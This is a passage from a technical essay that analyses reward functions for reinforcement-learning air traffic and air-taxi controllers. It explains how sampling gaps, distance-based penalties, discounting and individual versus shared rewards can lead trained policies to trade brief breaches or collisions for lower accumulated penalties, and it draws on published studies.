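The intruder covers 3 miles between checks. The whole breach can fall between two checks if the chord is shorter than that:

2√(9 − m²) < 3, so m > √6.75 ≈ 2.6 nautical miles

Whether the program misses a particular breach depends on when the checks occur. If their timing is random, the probability of missing it is 1 − chord ÷ 3, which is 28% for a pass at 2.8 miles and 49% for one at 2.9 miles. The probability is zero for passes closer than 2.6 miles. If all miss distances from zero to 3 miles are equally likely, the program misses about 4% of breaches at this closing speed. For the right-angle crossing at 636 knots, only passes beyond 2.8 miles can go unrecorded.

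Brittain and Wei chose the 12-second step partly so the program would check separation at regular intervals. If their test results come from the same checks, the near-perfect average could leave out a few breaches that began and ended between checks, all of them shallow.

The risk of missing a breach between checks depends on the width of the circle and the interval between checks. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) trained a policy to keep an aircraft at least 1,000 metres from a single intruder, in a simulator with one-second steps. At the simulator's highest speeds, the aircraft move at most 200 metres relative to each other per step, so a breach can go unrecorded only if the miss distance is above 995 metres. But an NMAC circle is only 1,000 feet across, and fast aircraft can cross all of it between one-second checks.

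| Threshold distance | Time between checks | Relative speed | Movement between checks | Closest pass that can go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 12 seconds | 900 knots | 3 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |
| 3 nautical miles | 12 seconds | 636 knots | 2.1 nautical miles | 2.8 nautical miles |
| 1,000 metres | 1 second | 389 knots | 200 metres | 995 metres |
| 500 feet | 1 second | 900 knots | 1,519 feet | A direct hit |
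| 500 feet | 4 seconds | 300 knots | 2,025 feet | A direct hit |

The last row represents two air taxis meeting head-on at 150 knots each, with four seconds between checks. SACD-A issues instructions every four seconds. It may well check for NMACs more often than that, but if it checked only when it issued instructions, it would miss about half of all direct hits at that speed.

Weinert and colleagues mention the same effect in simulations that update once a second. They consider it rare for ordinary NMACs, which is reasonable, because a pass through the centre can be missed only at relative speeds above about 590 knots. Their remedy is to interpolate positions between updates. A training program could do the same, or calculate the closest point of approach within each step.

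### Time, "well clear" and near collisions as measures of risk

Collision avoidance systems rely mainly on time. The usual measure, tau, approximates the time to closest approach as the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. At 3.1 miles, tau is 12.4 seconds for the head-on jets and infinite for the pair in trail, so it distinguishes two situations that receive the same distance reward.

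Tau can also understate danger. Two aircraft 0.6 miles apart and closing at 10 knots have a tau of 216 seconds, which suggests no urgency, yet a small turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore combines tau with a minimum distance. At 7,500 feet, the thresholds are a tau of 25 seconds and a distance of 0.55 nautical miles, according to Weibel and colleagues. Distance captures the danger that tau misses, which is a good reason to include it in a safety measure, but not to use it alone.

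Weibel and colleagues argue that a separation standard could be a time instead of a distance. They cite the definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which describes the minimum displacement that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. They were studying the US rule that pilots must pass "well clear" of other aircraft. The rule gives no number, so pilots use their judgement, but a drone's software needs a quantity it can calculate.

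A preliminary proposal from 2011 put the boundary where the probability of an NMAC reaches 5%. It would extend about 8,000 feet ahead, 3,000 feet to the sides and behind, and 300 feet up and down. Averaged over all directions, a tau of 45 seconds corresponds to about the same risk. Regulators later adopted a different standard. The team chose 5% partly because it was the lowest risk they had enough computing power to map properly.

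Osipychev and colleagues also designed their system to remain well clear, but used a circle of 1,000 metres, or about 3,300 feet. That is close to the proposed boundary at the sides and behind, but less than half the proposed distance ahead. Their policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the aircraft started at a distance and angle that made a breach unavoidable. Distance alone would not have identified those cases. The team also demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna in 2021, although it says the policy needs a separate safety monitor.

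Safety engineers can avoid relying on a distance formula by estimating the probability of an NMAC directly. Kuchar (2005), in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes a method that US, European and international aviation bodies have reviewed. It adds up the risk over many types of encounter:

P(NMAC) = sum of P(NMAC | situation) × P(situation)

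To obtain the risk ratio, analysts simulate millions of encounters, each with and without the avoidance system. They need models of the traffic, the sensors, the system's decisions and the response of pilots and aircraft. Kuchar also models altimeter error, because the real vertical separation can differ from the one the system calculates. A closest-intruder reward needs none of these models and so takes little computation, but it does not measure how likely a situation is to end badly.

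The NMAC is itself a proxy for collision. Weinert and colleagues traced its thresholds, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People involved at the time told them that aircraft size was a main consideration. The researchers found no technical justification for making the zone five times as wide as it is high. The thresholds are the same for two light aircraft at 100 knots as for two large cargo jets, although larger aircraft are more likely to collide when their centers pass a given distance apart.

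Aviation analysts have traditionally assumed that there are at least ten near mid-air collisions (NMACs) for every collision. Weinert and colleagues cite an empirical study by Kochenderfer and others, which found that probably fewer than 10% of NMACs end in a collision. Halving NMACs would therefore halve collisions only if the remaining NMACs were no more likely to end in a collision than before.

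*Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* says that air navigation providers typically report risk by counting losses of separation. These are a less direct measure of risk than collisions, but collisions are too rare to serve as a regular measure. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transport at about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every eight or nine years at more than 75 million flight hours a year. Proxies are therefore normal in aviation safety, although a reporting system, unlike a training program, does not optimise them.

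### How much a learner can recover by looking ahead

All these comparisons cover a single moment, and a defender of the distance reward can fairly object to that. The policy observes speeds as well as distances, and the return includes future rewards. A head-on approach may score well now, but it leads to large penalties at the next few checks, so the learner has an incentive to avoid it.

This works for closing speed. Over five checks, spanning just under a minute, the aircraft in trail receives −0.0845 each time, for a discounted total of −0.41. If the head-on jets pass without colliding, they are 0.1 miles apart at the second check and 2.9 miles apart at the third. Each jet receives −1 at both of those checks, and its discounted total over all five is −2.18. The comparison changes over a longer flight because the penalty for flying in trail keeps accumulating.

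At 3.1 miles it is too late for a speed instruction to help the head-on jets, so the learner has to act earlier. Training can encourage this because the discount factor still counts a penalty five minutes ahead at 78% of its full size. Test results suggest that trained policies act early. In the D2MAV-A experiments, an average of only 10 to 18 of the 30 aircraft, depending on the route layout, got through without a loss of separation under random speed instructions, compared with nearly all of them under the trained policy. Speed changes take time to open a gap, so the policy must have made many of its adjustments well before aircraft reached the 3-mile limit.

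Brittain and Wei's policy receives enough information to forecast encounters with the three closest intruders on fixed routes, but its observation may omit a fourth aircraft, in which case the policy cannot anticipate an encounter with it. D2MAV-A removes this limit.

Under the 2019 formula, the return depends only on the list of nearest distances at successive checks. Anything that changes a future entry in the list, such as closing speed or miss distance, therefore affects the return. Two flights with the same list have the same return, even if they differ in other ways.

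A reward based on distance to the nearest aircraft only partly accounts for crowding. An aircraft that flies for ten minutes with five neighbours around it can produce the same list of nearest-aircraft distances as one with a single neighbour, provided nothing goes wrong. If the simulator includes late responses, blocked radios and unexpected turns, being boxed in will sometimes lead to a breach of separation, which lowers the average return. But if simulated aircraft always follow instructions, training doesn't reward the policy for keeping an escape route open. Osipychev and colleagues, for example, assumed that the intruder would never react or change its plans.

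Whether the reward accounts for position error also depends on the simulator. If a designer gives the policy inaccurate positions but calculates the reward from the true ones, errors lead to penalties, and training encourages the policy to keep a larger margin. Training does not encourage this when both use exact positions, as in the system by Osipychev and colleagues.

A longer planning horizon does not correct the other omissions, because every future reward leaves out the same information. A second intruder inside 3 miles adds no penalty while the first is still closer. A formula based on horizontal distance does not include height differences. A breach that begins and ends between two checks is never recorded.

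## How adding up penalties can favour a brief breach

Training maximises the return, which adds up penalties over many steps. A small penalty that lasts can outweigh a large but brief one, so a policy can score better by flying dangerously close to another aircraft for a short time than by following it at a safe distance for several minutes. The comparisons below come from published coefficients, not the behaviour of trained controllers, except where a source reports a test.

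### Severity and duration in the 2019 formula

Under the 2019 formula, each 12-second step in loss of separation scores −1. Each step of permitted flight within 10 nautical miles of another aircraft scores between −0.05 and −0.085. One step in loss of separation therefore carries the same penalty as 12 to 20 steps of such flight, or about 2.4 to 4 minutes.

The total penalty for a breach depends on how long the breach lasts, not on how close the aircraft get. If two aircraft are on course to collide and neither reacts, they are within 3 miles of each other for the time it takes them to travel 6 miles relative to each other, so a faster approach gives a smaller penalty.

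| Collision course | Relative speed | Time within 3 miles | Approximate score for the breach | Permitted flight at 5 miles with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 900 knots | 24 seconds | −2 | 5 minutes |
| Right-angle crossing | 636 knots | 34 seconds | −2.8 | 8 minutes |
| Slow overtaking on one route | 60 knots | 6 minutes | −30 | 80 minutes |

The head-on encounter costs a fifteenth as much as the slow overtaking, although it leaves far less time to correct a mistake.

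A policy gains from a breach only if every safe alternative keeps the aircraft near others for a long time. Such cases were probably rare in the 2019 simulation, where Brittain and Wei appear to have spaced arrivals four to six minutes apart. A jet flying at 450 knots covers at least 30 miles in that time, so a small, early change of speed would usually have avoided a breach with little added penalty. This fits their near-perfect test results.

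### Trailing another air taxi or flying through it

AAM-Gym's formula for air taxis favours a brief breach much more strongly, because the penalty barely increases at the NMAC threshold. An aircraft scores −0.7 per step when its nearest neighbour is 1,000 metres away, −0.955 at 151 metres, and −1 in an NMAC. The testbed treats aircraft within 450 metres of each other as too close, which it calls a loss of well clear. An air taxi 1,000 metres behind another is more than twice that far away, but it still receives 70% of the NMAC penalty at every step.

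Suppose that one air taxi trails another at 1,000 metres for 100 steps. Its total is 100 × −0.7, or −70.

Now suppose that two air taxis, each flying at about 103 knots, collide while crossing at right angles. With four seconds per step, the interval in the later SACD-A system, they move 300 metres relative to each other per step. The distances at successive steps are 2,700 metres, 2,400 metres and so on down to zero, then back up to 2,700. The nine steps before the collision score −0.19, −0.28 and so on to −0.91, which add up to −4.95. The nine steps after it add the same again, and the collision itself adds −1. The total is −10.9, less than a sixth of the penalty for trailing.

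This assumes the simulator lets both aircraft keep flying afterwards. Brittain and colleagues count NMACs in AAM-Gym but do not mention removing the aircraft involved.

Discounting narrows the gap without closing it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trailing flight scores

−0.7 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −44.4

and the flight through the other aircraft scores −10.0.

| Flight | Total without discounting | Total discounted at 0.99 |
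|---|---|---|
| Trails at 1,000 metres for 100 steps | −70.0 | −44.4 |
| Crosses and collides | −10.9 | −10.0 |
| Crosses with a miss distance of 1,000 metres | −8.6 | −7.9 |

A collision scores 2.3 points worse than a crossing with a kilometre to spare, so a policy that must cross still scores higher by crossing safely. But that difference is only about as large as the penalty for three steps of trailing. With or without discounting, trailing for 16 steps, just over a minute, adds up to a larger penalty than the collision.

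An air taxi stuck behind another can do better than either of these by falling back. If it flies 50 knots slower than the aircraft ahead, it drops from 1,000 metres behind to 3,000 in about 19 steps, for a total penalty of roughly 8, and then incurs no distance penalty. A policy that maximised the return would do this whenever there was room. In dense traffic there may be no room, because an aircraft that falls back from one neighbour gets closer to the next.

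The remaining option is to overtake, but AAM-Gym's aircraft cannot turn or climb to do it. Their cruising speeds range from 87 to 150 knots, so a faster aircraft can catch up with a slower one in the same lane and would have to fly straight through it to get past. At a closing speed of 50 knots, going from 1,000 metres behind to 3,000 metres ahead incurs a total penalty of about 24, the same as trailing for 35 steps, or a little over two minutes.

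Some evidence indicates that this incentive did not dominate training. Brittain and colleagues report that NMACs became less frequent as the reward rose. That would happen if avoiding close encounters raised the score more than hurrying through them, which the formula suggests is true in uncrowded airspace.

### Leaving, waiting and hovering

When an aircraft leaves the simulation, its rewards stop. In Brittain and Wei's system, every reward is zero or negative, so an aircraft with close neighbours can score higher by leaving sooner. An aircraft 5 miles from its nearest neighbour avoids 1.05 points of penalties by leaving 14 steps earlier, which is slightly more than the penalty for one step in loss of separation.

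Air taxis can also avoid distance penalties by hovering. AAM-Gym and SACD-A use a step penalty to discourage this, but discounting limits its total. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 if it continues forever. An air taxi hovering indefinitely in empty airspace therefore loses less than one that spends a single step 1,000 metres from another aircraft. On a busy route, other aircraft would soon approach from behind, and the resulting distance penalties would probably discourage hovering more than the step penalty does.

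Brittain and colleagues found indirect signs of holding in AAM-Gym. A training run ended only when all 100 aircraft had landed, so a policy that held aircraft in the air completed fewer runs in the same computing time. After 100 hours, the algorithms had completed different numbers of runs, and the team concluded that the best algorithm had learned to separate aircraft with less holding. They think the step penalty led SACD-A's policy to prefer speeding up.

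Aziz and Wei identify deadlock as a more serious problem. If aircraft hover to let one another pass, none of them may ever arrive and the simulation may never end. Aziz and Wei therefore remove any aircraft that is more than 20 minutes late, a limit they base on battery life.

Their speed reward only partly discourages hovering, because a stationary aircraft can still earn some of it. If the top speed were 120 knots, an aircraft with a preferred speed of 60 knots would earn half the speed reward while hovering, as long as the program predicted no conflict.

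The printed reward also has no bonus for arriving. An aircraft one step from the exit can leave and earn nothing more, or stop and keep earning half the speed reward. If it stayed there indefinitely, its discounted total would be 50 times the full speed reward for one step. The printed reward would therefore favour waiting just short of the exit until the time limit, unless traffic arrived from behind. Whether trained aircraft had this incentive depends on how the code valued leaving the sector, which the paper does not describe.

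### When a near mid-air collision ends a worse penalty

In Aziz and Wei's system, an NMAC costs 100 points and removes the aircraft, so it also ends any penalty that the aircraft was paying. A penalty of p at every step has a discounted total of

p + 0.99p + 0.99²p + … = p ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100p

A lasting penalty above 1 per step would therefore cost more than an immediate NMAC.

Whether such penalties occur depends on weights that the paper omits. After losing separation, an aircraft receives a penalty at each step equal to the full conflict weight, α꜀, plus part of the distance weight, αₗ. At 3 nautical miles, that part is 41%. If both weights were 1, the penalty would be 1.41 per step, and the total for a loss of separation lasting 100 steps at that distance would be 141 points. If both were 0.5, the total would be about 70, and the NMAC would carry the larger penalty.

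A removed aircraft also loses all later speed reward, which matters most when the conflict will soon end. If a loss of separation lasts 69 seconds, the discount factor halves the value of rewards that come after it. Even if the aircraft earned nothing after those 69 seconds, the penalty would have to exceed 2 per step for an immediate NMAC to score better. If it instead flew at exactly its desired speed from then on, earning 0.83 per step (the rough lower bound worked out earlier for the speed weight, αᵥ), the penalty would have to exceed 2.8.

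The short time step also reduces the weight of later dangers. Aziz and Wei's controller acts every second, so a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the penalty for an NMAC five minutes ahead from 100 points to 4.9.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of trade-off in rewards for self-driving cars. They developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications, ten of which they examined closely, mostly with help from the original researchers.

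One check compares two trips whose ranking people would agree on. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, added one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that the crash scored 501 under this reward and the parked car scored zero.

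The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues tested how much risk they would tolerate. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Each crash then comes with p ÷ (1 − p) successful trips and half of a failed one, which gives

distance per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

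A reward designed for crossing intersections gave 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. Driving then has the same expected score as staying parked when the probability of success, p, is 0.835. For trips of 0.02 km, that means one crash every 0.11 km.

The stricter of the two rewards, for driving among pedestrians, had a figure of one crash every 1.02 km. The paper's appendix lists a crash score of −515.71 for this reward, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The 1.02 km figure comes from the full penalty of about −2,342, so the misprint does not affect the result.

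Knox and colleagues compared these figures with rates of police-reported crashes. Even under the stricter reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers and still count as acceptable. The estimates depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a policy early in training not to move at all. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper weight as the policy improves. All eight research groups that described their design process to them had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous driving.

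### The same audit applied to aircraft

AAM-Gym's reward ranks staying parked above crashing, but only because it includes no bonus for arriving. Every flight scores below zero, and an aircraft that never takes off scores zero. Staying parked therefore also scores higher than a successful flight, so there is no tolerable crash rate to calculate.

Knox and colleagues' method also works with other choices, as long as one option has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble. For an air taxi, the certain option could be to trail another aircraft at 1,000 metres for a set number of steps. The gamble could be to cross the other aircraft's route, ending with either a miss distance of 1,000 metres (−8.6) or a collision (−10.9). These totals are undiscounted, as in Knox and colleagues' method.

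| Trailing avoided | Score for trailing | Chance of collision at which both choices score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 13 steps (52 seconds) | −9.1 | 21% |
| 14 steps (56 seconds) | −9.8 | 52% |
| 15 steps (60 seconds) | −10.5 | 82% |
| 16 steps (64 seconds) | −11.2 | None; even a certain collision scores better |

No aviation authority would accept a 21% risk of collision to avoid 52 seconds of trailing. The air taxi in the table has only these two options, and one with room to fall back would have a better choice. The table still shows how small a penalty the formula adds for the collision itself.

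The 2019 formula gives similar results for a loss of separation. Suppose an aircraft can either fly for ten steps (two minutes) at a permitted 5 miles from its neighbour, or avoid this by risking a one-step breach. The ten steps carry a total penalty of 0.75 and the breach carries a penalty of 1, so risking the breach scores better if the chance of it happening is below 75%. If the breach would last three steps, the threshold is 25%.

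Auditing Aziz and Wei's reward in this way requires the missing weights. Knox and colleagues treat an incomplete description as a warning sign, and found that only one of the ten papers they examined fully described the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Knox and colleagues trace many of these problems to reward shaping. They were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used it, including one that rewarded larger distances from other vehicles. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely came with a separate statement of the true reward.

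Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out when shaping is safe, in the sense that it does not change which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The shaping reward for moving from one state to the next must then be

shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

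where γ is the discount factor. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated data preparation, restates the theorem in two parts. If the shaping reward has this form, every policy that is best with shaping is also best without it. If it does not, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is best with shaping is best without it.

The first part follows from adding up the shaping rewards over a flight of T steps:

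(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

When the shaping rewards are added up over a flight, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel, so an aircraft gains no shaping reward by circling back to where it started. The policy cannot influence the first state, so if the potential of the final state is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every flight that starts from the same state and cannot change how those flights rank.

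The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so any potential left at the end of an episode biases the total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grzes with showing in 2017 that this can change the best policy, but deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same to speed up learning.

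A plain distance penalty does not have the required form, because it depends on how close two aircraft are rather than on how that distance changes. Without discounting, a shaping reward must be zero whenever the state stays the same. The 2019 formula instead subtracts 0.06 from the reward at every step an aircraft stays 8 miles from another.

Even with discounting, no potential can reproduce the 2019 formula. With γ at 0.99, an aircraft that stays where it is receives −0.01Φ per step. To match the 2019 scores of −0.06 at 8 miles and −0.075 at 5 miles, the potential would have to be 6 at 8 miles and 7.5 at 5 miles. Moving from 8 miles to 5 in one step would then have to produce a reward of 0.99 × 7.5 − 6, or +1.425, but the formula gives a penalty.

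The theorem proves that the distance penalty misleads a learner in some environment, but not that it does so in any particular traffic. The choice between trailing and colliding in AAM-Gym is an example of such an environment.

Using AAM-Gym's distance term as a potential would reverse that choice. Suppose the basic reward is −1 for each step in an NMAC and zero otherwise. If both flights start from the same state and end out of range of other traffic, shaping adds the same constant to each flight's total. Apart from that constant, trailing scores zero however long it lasts, and the collision scores −1, or −0.91 after discounting. The learner still gets feedback on distance at every step, because getting closer lowers the potential.

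The guarantee also has practical limits. It concerns the best possible policy, which a neural network may never find. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical result assumes a potential that is fixed during training, and examines whether the guarantee still holds under common techniques such as rescaling rewards.

### A potential built on the nearest aircraft

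Mollinga and van Hoof (2020) used this kind of shaping in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*. They trained a controller for a circular airspace with a radius of 150 km and no fixed routes. The simulator creates aircraft in pairs that will crash unless the controller acts. Every five seconds, the controller can change each aircraft's height, speed or heading by one increment, or change nothing.

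The basic reward is +1 for each step at the desired height, speed and heading, −1 for each step with another aircraft inside a surrounding "penalty area", and −100 for a crash. The potential depends on the traffic. If no other aircraft is nearby, it is minus the aircraft's total deviation from its desired height, speed and heading. If one is inside the penalty area, the potential depends on the horizontal distance x and the vertical distance y to the closest neighbour:

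Φ = −b + |c₁x + c₂y| + |c₂y − c₁x|

Here b, c₁ and c₂ are constants. For positive constants and distances, the two absolute values add up to twice the larger of c₁x and c₂y. The potential therefore depends on whichever separation is larger after scaling, much as real rules require either the horizontal or the vertical minimum. This treats height more sensibly than straight-line distance does.

In a wider "detection area" around the penalty area, the potential is zero. An aircraft that is off its desired height receives a bonus when another one comes into detection range, because its potential rises from a negative number to zero. Under a plain distance reward, such a bonus could encourage a policy to seek out traffic. Here the aircraft loses this bonus when the other one moves out of range, apart from the effect of discounting, which the theorem already takes into account. But it keeps the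 bonus if it leaves the airspace while the other is still in range. Mollinga and van Hoof do not mention setting the potential to zero at exit, so an aircraft that leaves off target with no traffic nearby may also keep a penalty. That would break the guarantee, although the bias would encourage the correct exits that the designers wanted.

Mollinga and van Hoof tested the controller on simulated 24-hour periods, with traffic density based on a busy European control centre. At normal density, the better of their two networks had a median of zero crashes and prevented 89.8% of potential conflicts. It also gave each aircraft about 64 more instructions than necessary. Typically, one aircraft climbed to avoid another, started to descend once it was clear, came too close again and climbed again. Mollinga and van Hoof attribute this to the network's input, which shows that another aircraft is in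 an area but not exactly how far away it is.

Shaping of this kind preserves the best policy for the basic reward, so it also preserves any bad trade-off that policy makes. In Mollinga and van Hoof's reward, the penalty for a crash equals the penalty for 100 steps, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds, with another aircraft in the penalty area. Designers still have to decide whether that ratio is right.

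## When each aircraft is scored on its own nearest neighbour

Brittain and Wei train one network for all aircraft but score each aircraft on its own nearest neighbour, so only the two aircraft in a loss of separation receive the penalty. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* keeps this rule for D2MAV-A. Both papers say the rule encourages cooperation. It does so within a pair, but an aircraft can cause a loss of separation between two others without changing its own score.

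### Who pays when one aircraft slows down

Suppose three jets fly along one route under the 2019 formula. A is 4 nautical miles behind B, and C is 5 miles behind A. B then slows by 60 knots, so A closes on it at a mile a minute. A can slow down to keep its distance from B, but C will then close on A at the same rate. The table gives each aircraft's calculated score for one step.

| Outcome | B | A | C | Sum |
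|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its speed and gets within 2.9 miles of B | −1 | −1 | −0.075 | −2.075 |
| A slows, but C does not and gets within 2.9 miles of A | −0.08 | −1 | −1 | −2.08 |
| A slows, and C slows in time to stay 4 miles behind | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

A is penalised for a loss of separation with C just as it is for one with B, so the individual reward already gives A a reason to consider the aircraft behind it. Being too close to both at once adds no further penalty, because only the nearest aircraft counts.

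A has no incentive to prevent a conflict one aircraft further back. If C slows to stay clear of A, a fourth jet, D, may get within 2.9 miles of C. C and D then score −1 each, while A still scores −0.08, as it would if D had stayed clear. If the reward were the average over all four aircraft, A would score −0.54, so training could discourage the initial braking.

A milder conflict of interest can arise with only three aircraft. Suppose B is 6 miles ahead of A, and C is 10.5 miles behind A. If A drops back by a mile, A and B each gain 0.005 per step, but C loses 0.0525 because it now has a neighbour within 10 miles. The move increases A's individual reward but would reduce a reward shared by all three.

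### Crediting an action with other aircraft's returns

Brittain and Wei say that using one network lets them train a model that "improves the joint expected return of all agents". Whether training maximises that joint return also depends on which returns the learning algorithm uses to judge each action.

Let gᵢ be the change to the network's weights that would make aircraft i's action more likely, and let Rⱼ be the return of aircraft j after that action. Leaving aside refinements such as subtracting a predicted return, the two kinds of training adjust the weights in these directions:

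individual returns: sum over i of Rᵢ × gᵢ

joint return: sum over i and j of Rⱼ × gᵢ

With four aircraft, the joint version has 16 products, and the individual version keeps four of them. One of the 12 it drops pairs A's braking with D's return. *Breaking the mold* (2024) derives the joint version for two agents that share a policy, where each agent's value multiplies the terms for both agents' actions. Le and Ta (2026) note in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that training on local rewards ignores these cross-effects completely.

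A shared network still helps, because it learns from every position in the queue. In D's position, it learns to slow down earlier when the aircraft ahead brakes. If D always has the room and time to slow down, the chain causes no loss of separation, and it does no harm that A's score leaves out D. The problem remains when D has another aircraft close behind it or receives its instruction late.

Training on the average return removes the conflict of interest if the algorithm credits A's action with everyone's later rewards and finds the best policy. A also has to observe enough of the queue to tell when braking is risky. Any flaws in the reward formula remain, and averaging lets small gains for many aircraft outweigh a loss of separation for two. For example, if two aircraft 6 miles from their nearest neighbours lost separation for one step, 28 others might be able to move from 6 miles to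 more than 10. The two would lose 1.86 points between them and the others would gain 1.96, so the shared reward would be higher with the breach than without it.

### Knock-on conflicts in simulated traffic

Researchers call such a chain a domino effect, and each new conflict caused by an avoidance manoeuvre a secondary conflict. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020), in *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, studied secondary conflicts in simulated drone traffic, with about 211 drones in the air at once and a minimum horizontal separation of 400 metres. A geometric program calculated each manoeuvre, and a learned policy chose how far ahead the program should look and whether to change the drone's speed, heading or height.

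The team trained three versions of the policy. The first was penalised one point for each loss of separation. The second was penalised 1,000 points for each loss of separation and one for each conflict, and the third 100 points for each loss of separation and one for each second in conflict. Penalising conflicts reduced their number, but the first version had the fewest losses of separation.

Ribeiro and her co-authors cite Hoekstra's earlier argument that a moderate number of secondary conflicts can help, because traffic spreads into unused airspace as each aircraft displaces the next. A reward that penalised A for every conflict further down the queue could therefore discourage useful movement. The experiment supports this only modestly, because the version with the fewest losses barely improved during training. That version also relied almost entirely on changes of speed and heading, while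 the other two changed height in about 80% of manoeuvres, which created conflicts in new layers.

Van der Hoff's master's thesis, *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Air Traffic Control* (2020), describes a clearer failure of coordination. Simulated jets over the Netherlands learned to reach their assigned runways by changing only their heading. Each received +1 for landing and −1 for a loss of separation. In light traffic to one runway, the jets formed lanes and gave way to one another. In heavier traffic to seven runways, jets bound for one of Amsterdam's runways got stuck circling clockwise in what van der Hoff calls a "tornado". New arrivals made it harder for the others to leave the circle and land, and many of the losses of separation happened there.

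Van der Hoff attributes the jam partly to individual rewards. Two aircraft that lose separation share the penalty, but a landing earns a reward only for the aircraft that lands, even though it makes room for those waiting. He also notes that the policy had no memory of earlier positions, and that speed changes might have prevented some deadlocks. He recommends shared rewards but did not test them, so his results don't show how much each factor contributed.

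### Sharing the reward, and what it costs

In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper for the European air traffic research programme SESAR, Badea, Groot and colleagues argue for a shared reward because it is often unclear which aircraft caused a loss of separation. A shared reward also penalises third parties whose actions contributed to the loss. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to road traffic, giving all the controllers of speed limits and motorway ramps an identical reward to prevent "self-interested local games".

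Badea and colleagues add up the rewards of all aircraft in the airspace. Each loss of the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles carries a penalty of 10. Smaller terms encourage each aircraft to fly towards its target at its preferred speed. Every five seconds, the policy gives each aircraft a new heading and speed, based on that aircraft's state and, in the more stable version, its two closest neighbours.

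The policy trained with 10 aircraft averaged 0.52 losses of separation per episode with 10 aircraft and 7.22 with 20. Doubling the number of aircraft raises the number of possible pairs about fourfold, from 45 to 190, but losses rose almost fourteenfold. Badea and colleagues suggest that the policy needed training in denser traffic and information about more neighbours. A separate version that could also change altitude averaged 1.48 losses after training with 20 aircraft, which supports the suggestion about denser traffic. Badea and colleagues did not train a version with individual rewards, so these results cannot show whether sharing the reward helped.

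The drawback of sharing a reward is the credit assignment problem. If A brakes just as two distant aircraft lose separation, A's reward falls even though its braking didn't cause the loss. Such coincidences average out only over many episodes. Suppose 30 aircraft have independent returns with equal variance. The standard deviation of their sum is √30, or about 5.5, times that of one return, while A's influence on the total is no larger than before. The learner then needs about 30 times as many episodes to measure that influence equally well.

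Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, compared the shared and individual rewards directly and found a large drawback of this kind. Their drones divided up inspection tasks on a grid, and the simulation assumed that they avoided collisions automatically. On a 5-by-5 grid with up to 10 drones, both rewards led to similar success rates. As the grid grew to 8 by 8 with 26 drones, success fell sharply under the shared reward but stayed close to 100% under the individual one, though the individual reward included a collective bonus for finishing all the tasks.

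Other tasks show little or no such disadvantage. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites work on the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared a network and were trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents trained with methods designed to work out each agent's contribution.

Le and Ta propose a compromise that would suit the queue of jets. Their method counts another agent's rewards towards an agent's action only from the moment the action could have affected that other agent. D's later penalties would count against A's braking, but those of an aircraft across the sector would not. In a food-gathering game, one standard algorithm scored 0.66 with local rewards, 0.68 with a shared reward and 0.89 with this method. In a StarCraft-like game, the method did not improve results when it had to learn which agents affect one another. Le and Ta did not test it on aircraft.

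### Neighbours that do not carry the system

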